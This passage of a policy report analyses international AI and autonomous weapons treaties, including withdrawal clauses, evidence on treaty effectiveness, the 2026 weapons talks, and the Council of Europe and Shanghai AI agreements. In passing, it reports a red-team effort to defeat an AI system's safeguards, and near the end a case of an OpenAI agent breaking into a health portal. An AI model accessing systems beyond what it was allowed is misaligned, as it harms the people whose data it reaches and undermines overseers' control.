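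Even if the parties could lower a training cap quickly, each cut would require inspectors to find smaller clusters of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working.

### Ending or loosening an AI treaty

Governments will hesitate to accept strict limits on AI without knowing how the limits end. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should have to happen before the parties relax a cap on training. The older treaties Finke surveyed set out how a dissatisfied country can leave, but none sets out how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose.

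| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Reason required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | None | Japan, in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then made indefinite | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, leaving in 2002 |
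| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Ozone agreements (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | One year, after a four-year wait | None | Nobody |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after a three-year wait | None | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

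The table differs from Finke's survey in two places. Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three. Finke also says the naval treaty lasted 24 years, but it ended after about 14.

A long notice period does not seem to stop a determined country from leaving a treaty. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 (Environmental Law Institute, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*). Requiring a country to give reasons for leaving can create disputes over whether the withdrawal counts. Many countries still do not accept that North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so countries disagree about whether it is breaking the treaty or is no longer bound by it.

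The landmine ban, which Finke does not cover, lets countries withdraw on six months' notice, but an unusual clause keeps a country at war bound until the fighting ends. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. The clause did not stop them, since none was at war yet. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if countries left when they expected a race, before anyone had broken the rules.

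Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap mainly by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, and how much freedom they leave to governments. These aims conflict, since a fixed expiry date is clear but unrelated to safety, while progress in safety research is much more relevant but hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had counted the first result as proof of safety, governments would have relaxed the cap too early.

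The paper therefore recommends applying the cap for five years while a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The 1985 ozone convention also began with research, but it left the restrictions for later. Finke would impose them at once because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

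A party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that learned of such a project at the start could leave in time to compete. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly catch up.

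This is a sensible answer to the outsider problem, but it offers weaker protection against other signatories. The United States or China could prepare quietly, give notice and leave its rival four months to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing country disable its large chip clusters first. Those terms are safer for the countries that stay, but they make it much harder to persuade countries to sign. A government that wanted to resume the race could also refuse every proposed condition for five years and then vote against an extension.

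A fixed cap would not stop AI from advancing during those five years, because training would keep getting more efficient. Finke accepts that such a cap slows AI development but does not pause it. The parties would need the power to tighten the cap as well as a plan for relaxing it.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Making treaties quickly is of little use if they don't change what countries do. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined existing research to try to settle whether they do. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They pooled the 82 better ones, which contained 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

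The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, child deaths and the use of torture. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision. They then averaged the results within each policy field and tested whether certain treaty features were associated with better results. The table combines their findings with counts of enforcement clauses from Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022).

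| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement clauses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

A few treaties seemed to do harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. The brief suggests that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

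Among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If this is right, AI proposals that rely on reporting and inspection without penalties are less likely to work.

But the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement clauses, and both were environmental. That is too few to infer much about what enforcement would do for an agreement on AI.

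The use of Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, also favours trade treaties. If one treaty raised trade by 2% with a standard error of 0.5%, it would score 4. A treaty that cut deaths by 20% with a standard error of 15% would score only 1.3, although saving a fifth of the victims would matter far more. Trade estimates tend to be precise because economists have decades of figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers on war or torture have much less data.

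Well before 2022, critics of this kind of research had also pointed out that countries may choose to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, so a treaty can look effective without having changed anything. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can restrain even these countries after they join. Chilton and Posner (2018) add that long-term trends in countries' behaviour can distort estimates of a treaty's effect.

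Short studies can also miss slow effects. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* found no significant effect on child mortality, but its comparison was valid only for about 1991 to 1995, because the comparison countries soon joined the convention too. The paper acknowledges that any effect on mortality may take longer to appear.

The Montreal Protocol was far more successful than the average treaty. Within about twenty years of the protocol, countries had phased out more than 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. This was partly because substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable. But the protocol also combined trade restrictions with limits that its parties could tighten quickly, and an AI treaty could copy both.

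Hoffman and colleagues' most surprising result is that treaties had their largest effects when countries signed them, much smaller effects at ratification and none at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiations may change how governments behave. If so, the long wait for ratifications matters less than the first table suggests, and an AI treaty could do some good before it became binding. A less encouraging explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the effects attributed to the treaty come from that earlier decision.

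The study is least informative about the AI treaties that people most want. A successful ban on a technology not yet in use leaves little to measure. Nobody can count how many soldiers the ban on blinding laser weapons has protected, for example. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* argues that, for this reason, people probably underestimate how often states hold back from a technology. Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, which favours starting with a few leading AI states. But their sample included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out SALT, START and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow.

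## What the autonomous weapons talks show

Since 2014 governments have been trying to add rules on autonomous weapons, one use of AI, to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have already spent longer on this than most of the eight technology treaties took from first proposal to entry into force. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It works through protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

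The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Anews explains that someone who switches on such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Some of these weapons do not use AI. Campaigners say armies already use drones that attack on their own, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

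### From discussion to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first expert meetings to 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a standing group of government experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Kommersant quotes one principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. That principle does not specify how closely people must supervise the weapon.

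By the review conference of December 2021, forty countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a treaty, mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, but few states supported it. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022, subject to funding.

In November 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described it as a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas. Both descriptions are fair. The wording let governments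 work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

In den Bosch introduced that text in 2024 and kept revising it. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens by warning that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does. The Lieber Institute describes the text as taking a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and regulate the rest.

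The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). By his account, the agreed elements define lethal autonomous weapons, require enough human judgment and control to comply with the law, and cover ways to reduce risk and hold people accountable. The American delegate particularly welcomed the definition because the group had long been unable to agree on one.

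The states reached consensus on a weaker text. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-chosen targets before a strike. Austria complained to the preparatory meeting about fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. Even so, Austria and Human Rights Watch thought that enough remained to start negotiating a treaty.

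### The review conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing that. They wanted a new protocol within a year, according to Kommersant. The United States had suggested in early October that negotiations take five years, as Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) reports.

The seven had wide support at the UN. In October the First Committee of the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

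This overstates the support for a treaty, because a state could vote to negotiate an instrument without wanting a binding one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty during the conference.

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and stalled the same morning, when Russia objected to letting observers take part, including the European Union and campaign groups, and stopped the parties from adopting an agenda. Russia complained of irresponsible behaviour by the EU, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russian objections to observers had also forced the parties to hold their 2024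 annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

Russia later demanded many changes to the final document's wording. On Friday a diplomat said that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations, but did not name it.

The parties reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

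| Date of mandate | What the expert group had to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "Possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
| November 2023 | Elements of an instrument, legal form left open | 30 days over 2024–2026 |
| November 2026 | An instrument, with a recommendation on its legal form | 2027 and 2028 |

What the experts must elaborate has changed more than the verb in their mandate. In 2021 they already had to "elaborate", but only possible measures (United Nations, 2022). A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty, since the General Assembly used the same word when it set up the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the autonomous weapons group does not know whether it is, and any party can still block a recommendation that the result should be binding.

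Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to Anews, Nakamitsu said the path to one was "still open". She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how they were carrying out the existing convention.

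The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. In a statement reported in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it argued that rules had become more urgent because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of their developers and users.

### Who prevented a stronger mandate

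Accounts of the conference agree that Russia was the most obstructive country, but they differ on how much blame other countries deserve. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel, and ABC Color reports that all three held up the sessions because they opposed a binding instrument.

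The Guardian's account, as relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, is more favorable to the Americans. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had acted in bad faith, whereas American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. The newspaper also reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one.

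France's position may explain part of the confusion, because reporters could reasonably have put France on either side. In September its delegate said that France could accept a mandate to negotiate. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an account from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that during the conference France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures.

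Most likely, Russia resisted almost any progress, while the United States was willing to work on an instrument but would not promise to make it binding. If so, the conference would probably have failed to agree on a treaty even without Russia.

Russia's stated argument in September was a version of the view that existing law is enough. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to decide how to keep control of its own autonomous weapons. The American delegate asked for more sessions and specialist subgroups to work out how the law of war applies. India worried that strict rules would stigmatise new technology and hinder legitimate research.

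These are real objections, but the argument from existing law has a weakness. If the law of war already requires human control, a protocol that spells this out should barely restrict a law-abiding army. Governments that resist such a protocol presumably expect its details to restrict them.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty can write one outside the convention without Russia's permission. Supporters of earlier bans did this for landmines in 1997 and later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After talks within the convention failed to ban cluster munitions, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch also gave the figure of 15 months when she rejected the American proposal of five years for autonomous weapons.

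The General Assembly offers another route, since it can start negotiations by a vote. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference, so its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week. China abstained but joined seven years later.

In September, Panama raised a less familiar option, Article 8 of the weapons convention. It allows a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, to call a conference to consider a new protocol, and Human Rights Watch had already counted 70 in favour of negotiations. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus. Russia could therefore delay the text at the last stage instead of the first.

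One argument for an autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers is that it could still discourage them from making or using such weapons. The United States never joined the cluster munitions ban, yet the last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because political opposition had made sales difficult. A treaty would also give courts, investors and arms suppliers in member states a definite rule to apply.

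The case against is that the countries most likely to use the weapons would remain free to do so. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Customary law would not solve this problem either, since it does not bind persistent objectors. A country facing a better-armed neighbour may also be reluctant to give up a weapon that the neighbour keeps.

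Even some supporters of tighter rules do not want to move the talks out of the convention. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. South Korea and Japan stressed that the convention includes the major powers. Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, objects to the exclusion of non-members, and its delegates shouted at the president about it on the last day. A General Assembly process would at least admit everyone.

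Russia's participation in the talks is valuable only if it eventually agrees to something. It has accepted a definition and a principle of human control, more than it had agreed to in 2021. That gives supporters of a treaty some reason to use the two years they have, but little reason to accept another extension in 2028. They could draft a treaty in the meantime to make their threat to leave the talks credible.

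### The five tests applied to autonomous weapons

The rules proposed in the talks mostly extend past practice. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal, so banning an autonomous version would make the law clearer without changing it much. The Red Cross also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, even in attacks that would otherwise be lawful. This would be a new rule, and the parties have not accepted it.

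A protocol would be an ordinary instrument, and it would bind states. The text no longer refers to design and development, so it also has less to do with the companies that build the technology.

The talks offer the least guidance on compliance. The convention has no inspectors, and the Lieber Institute describes a draft that relied on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. Checking another country's weapons would be very difficult, because a software change could let a drone that had needed an operator's approval attack without it. A protocol could therefore fit past treaty practice on compliance simply because negotiators had not addressed verification.

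The talks have been slow. If the group finishes in 2028, fourteen years will have passed since the first expert meeting, and any protocol would still need twenty states to accept it and would enter into force six months after that. But the elapsed time overstates how much work governments have put in. Formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 add up to thirty days, or six working weeks, and the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Governments could go much faster if they treated the subject as an emergency and agreed on what they wanted.

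### From weapons to transformative AI

In some respects, this case makes a treaty on transformative AI look harder than it is. Armies want autonomous weapons because the danger falls mainly on the enemy, so governments lack the shared fear that might lead the United States and China to hold back from superintelligence. Those two countries could also reach a deal without 126 other parties. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, although it would not commit to a treaty. A limit on training large models would also be easier to check than a limit on drones, since autonomous targeting can run on a chip small enough for a drone to carry.

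The weapons case was easier in other respects. The negotiators started from the law of war, which they all said they accepted, and discussed a fairly narrow class of military equipment. Talks on advanced AI would begin with no comparable body of agreed rules, and strict limits would affect one of the world's largest industries.

Talks on superintelligence would probably face the same difficulty over definitions. Governments took twelve years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, even though armies could already point to examples, and there are no examples of superintelligence yet.

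The deletion of "design and development" is more worrying for anyone who wants to restrict how companies build advanced AI. In den Bosch said that the agreed elements still include measures for various stages of a weapon's life, so the subject has not disappeared entirely. But Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text even though it was not binding and concerned only weapons. A binding limit on the development of civilian AI would require them to accept much more.

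## What the Council of Europe and Shanghai treaties on AI contain

Russia and the United States refused to promise a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but each has signed a binding treaty about AI. In September 2024, under President Biden, the United States signed the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. In July 2026, Russia signed the agreement that founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Both treaties were easier to sign than a weapons ban because the first gives governments wide discretion and the second seems mainly to offer them help.

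### What the Council of Europe convention requires

TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the treaty took two years of work and involved the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and the Vatican. Ministers adopted the treaty, formally the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, on 17 May 2024. It covers AI's effects on people's rights, elections and courts. None of its rules depend on how capable a system is.

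Each party chooses its own laws or other measures, which should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. Some of the duties are still fairly concrete:

- People whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions, and to complain to an authority.
- People dealing with an AI system should learn that it is not a person, where the context calls for this.
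- Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, these include testing before first use.
- Parties must consider whether to suspend or ban uses that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a welfare office used software to refuse someone's benefits, for example, the claimant would have to be given enough information to contest the refusal. This is a real protection, but the duty to consider a ban does not require governments to impose one, and "where appropriate" leaves the decision about testing largely to each government.

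When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed this freedom to fit the measures to each country's own legal system, according to Meta.mk. The same freedom could also appeal to a government that wanted to do very little.

### What the convention leaves out

In a statement quoted by TRT World, the Council of Europe said that the treaty covers "the entire lifecycle of AI systems", but Article 3 makes large exceptions.

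The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's use of a frontier model could therefore be exempt from every specific duty in the convention, though not from the human rights law that already binds the government.

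The third exception covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most work on training a new model would fall within the exception. A dangerous test might not, but the government concerned would usually be the first to judge whether it did, using information from the developer.

These exceptions could have become an excuse to weaken older obligations, a concern Just Security raised about new AI treaties in general. Article 21 guards against this by preserving the rights people already have under national law and other treaties, even where the convention adds little to them.

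### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's main principles and duties to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

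Only three of the 21 signatories have made such a declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the principles and duties to private companies. The EU will apply them, through its 2024 AI Act, to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

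The AI Act was already law when the EU ratified the convention, so the EU's choice, though it sounds the most demanding, imposed few if any new duties on companies in Europe. But a treaty commitment now backs part of the EU's own legislation, which would make that part somewhat more awkward to repeal once the convention is in force.

The remaining 18 signatories include the United States and Britain, where several of the leading AI developers are based. If the United States ratified, it could choose other measures and argue that its existing consumer and civil rights laws were enough. Other parties might disagree, but none could make it adopt the stricter option.

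### Follow-up without a court

A Conference of the Parties would supervise the Council of Europe convention. It could recommend how to interpret the text, consider additions and help settle disputes. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each would also need at least one national body with enough independence and resources to oversee compliance.

The conference would have no inspectors and no power to punish. The evidence from Hoffman and colleagues is limited, but it gives little reason to expect reports alone to achieve much.

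The conference could give governments a place to argue about what the convention means, as the Global Forum did for road traffic. Amending the convention would be harder, because the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers would have to approve any amendment and every party would then have to accept it. This process is slower than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. A separate protocol on frontier AI could avoid requiring unanimity, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

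### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
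| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe treaty. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reached the EU's governments on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament later approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The Council of Europe recorded the ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova.

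The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. All 27 EU countries are members of the Council of Europe, but none has signed separately. Unless one does, the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed and four (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye) have not.

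**The convention was not in force in early December 2026.** To be in force by then, it needed a fifth ratification by the end of August. On 23 October, the Dutch database, which has generally recorded changes to this treaty within about a month, still showed only the EU's ratification. A fifth ratification in December would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027.

That would be a normal pace for the Council of Europe. Its 2001 cybercrime convention also required five ratifications, including three by members, and took about two years and seven months from opening for signature to entry into force. The AI convention would match this if it entered into force next April. But it needs four more ratifications first, and North Macedonia, for one, still planned a legal analysis before ratifying.

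### What the Shanghai agreement creates

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

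The functions are more revealing than the aims. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists three main ones:

1. harmonising technical standards
2. making AI products work together
3. supporting open-source AI.

Members would also share experience, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and help introduce AI in industry and medicine, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of countries in the Global South, as Yicai reported.

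Russia's government also hopes for commercial benefits. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. This is an ordinary reason to join an international organisation, but it has little to do with restraining AI.

This account rests on summaries that the Chinese and Russian governments gave the press, not on the text of the agreement, which Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published. The summaries do not cover the agreement's organs, voting rules, funding or conditions for entry into force. They also mention no training limit, inspections or duty to report incidents. The agreement could still place duties on AI development that the summaries omit, but China and Russia were eager to advertise the organisation, and a binding limit on development would have been its most newsworthy feature.

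Some of WAICO's working arrangements were apparently still unsettled after the signing. According to Rambler, Russia's foreign ministry said it would keep helping to improve the organisation's mechanisms so that they reflected every member's interests. The ministry also wanted WAICO to treat the UN as the central forum for discussing AI, which suggests that Moscow did not want a rival to the UN's own talks.

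China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported, and China's foreign ministry said it was the first country to do so. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree, which has the same international legal effect as ratification once Russia notifies China, the depositary that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. Vesti reported on 18 November that the decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to give this notice.

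It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Klerk.ru says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The agreement could enter into force that soon if it needs only a few ratifications. The founding convention of China's previous project of this kind, an international mediation organisation in Hong Kong, entered into force about three months after countries signed it in May 2025.

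### The older treaties behind the clauses

Most of what these two treaties do has a close precedent, and where they differ from it they usually ask for less.

| New treaty | What it provides | Closest older treaty | How the older treaty compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Broad duties and a conference that meets when needed | UN climate convention (1992) | Similar duties in form, but the conference normally meets every year |
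| Council of Europe | Parties may exempt national security | European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | No general exemption, so governments must justify each restriction |
| Council of Europe | Parties choose how to deal with companies | Cybercrime convention (2001) | Parties must make companies liable for certain crimes committed for their benefit |
| Council of Europe | Reports, and negotiation of disputes | European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | Individuals can take a government to court |
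| Council of Europe | Five ratifications, three by members | Cybercrime convention (2001) | The same |
| WAICO | Promotes cooperation and wider access to AI | Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (2009) | Also promotes a technology instead of restricting it |
| WAICO | Harmonises technical standards | Civil aviation convention (1944) | Members must report where their rules differ from the standards |

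Judged by the five tests, the Council of Europe convention follows past treaty practice in almost every respect. Its rules on information and risk assessment are more specific than earlier human rights law, but they protect the same rights. It binds states and relies on their own reports to check compliance.

WAICO is probably even less novel, though its voting rules could change that judgement. If China had a veto or a permanent majority, the organisation would be less equal than its slogan of "shared benefits" implies. If every member had one vote, African countries would have more influence there than in most discussions of frontier AI.

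Countries signed the WAICO agreement less than a year after China proposed it. That was faster than every treaty in the earlier comparison except the one on nuclear accidents, which also required little of its signatories.

### Two memberships that barely overlap

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the 29 original signatories. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all 29. The site is best known for covering cars, but its list agrees with Stan's regional counts.

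| Region | Original signatories of the WAICO agreement, 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

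Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to 37. The Chinese government now counts 38 founding members, but its November statement did not list them.

Georgia is the only one of the Shanghai treaty's 37 signatories that has also signed the Council of Europe convention. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU have signed the convention, while China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia have signed the Shanghai treaty. Australia took part in the Council of Europe negotiations but has not signed the convention. India, South Korea and Singapore have signed neither.

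The United States and China want different things from AI diplomacy, but the split partly reflects what each treaty offers, so it is not simply one between hostile blocs. A country with few chips and few AI researchers may care more about access to technology than about a European list of safeguards. The official summaries mention no rule against WAICO's members joining other agreements, and Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed in Shanghai and then endorsed the Call for Control two months later.

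Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate its convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite them. China is one of these countries, so it cannot sign today.

### Whether either treaty reaches the most capable systems

The Council of Europe convention defines an AI system broadly enough to include every frontier model. The convention is therefore relevant to these models, but it does not necessarily restrain the companies that build them.

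If an American company trains a model far more capable than any before it, the convention's research exception probably applies during development. If the US military or an intelligence agency uses the model, the defence or security exception probably applies. If the company sells it to the public, the convention would require the United States to address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the United States has not ratified the convention, and it is not in force.

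The Medicare breach is a harder case. OpenAI's agent was an internal system, but company staff were already using it, so lawyers could dispute whether it was "not yet made available for use". They could also argue that a test in which an agent breaks into a health portal has the potential to interfere with privacy, even though this portal held only aggregate statistics. Even if Australia won both arguments, the United States had no duty under the convention in June 2026, and Australia was not a party entitled to complain.

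The convention could best reach frontier models through the EU, whose AI Act sets special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies must assess and reduce serious risks from these models and report serious incidents. But these duties come from EU law, and would apply to an American company selling its model in Europe even if the convention did not exist.

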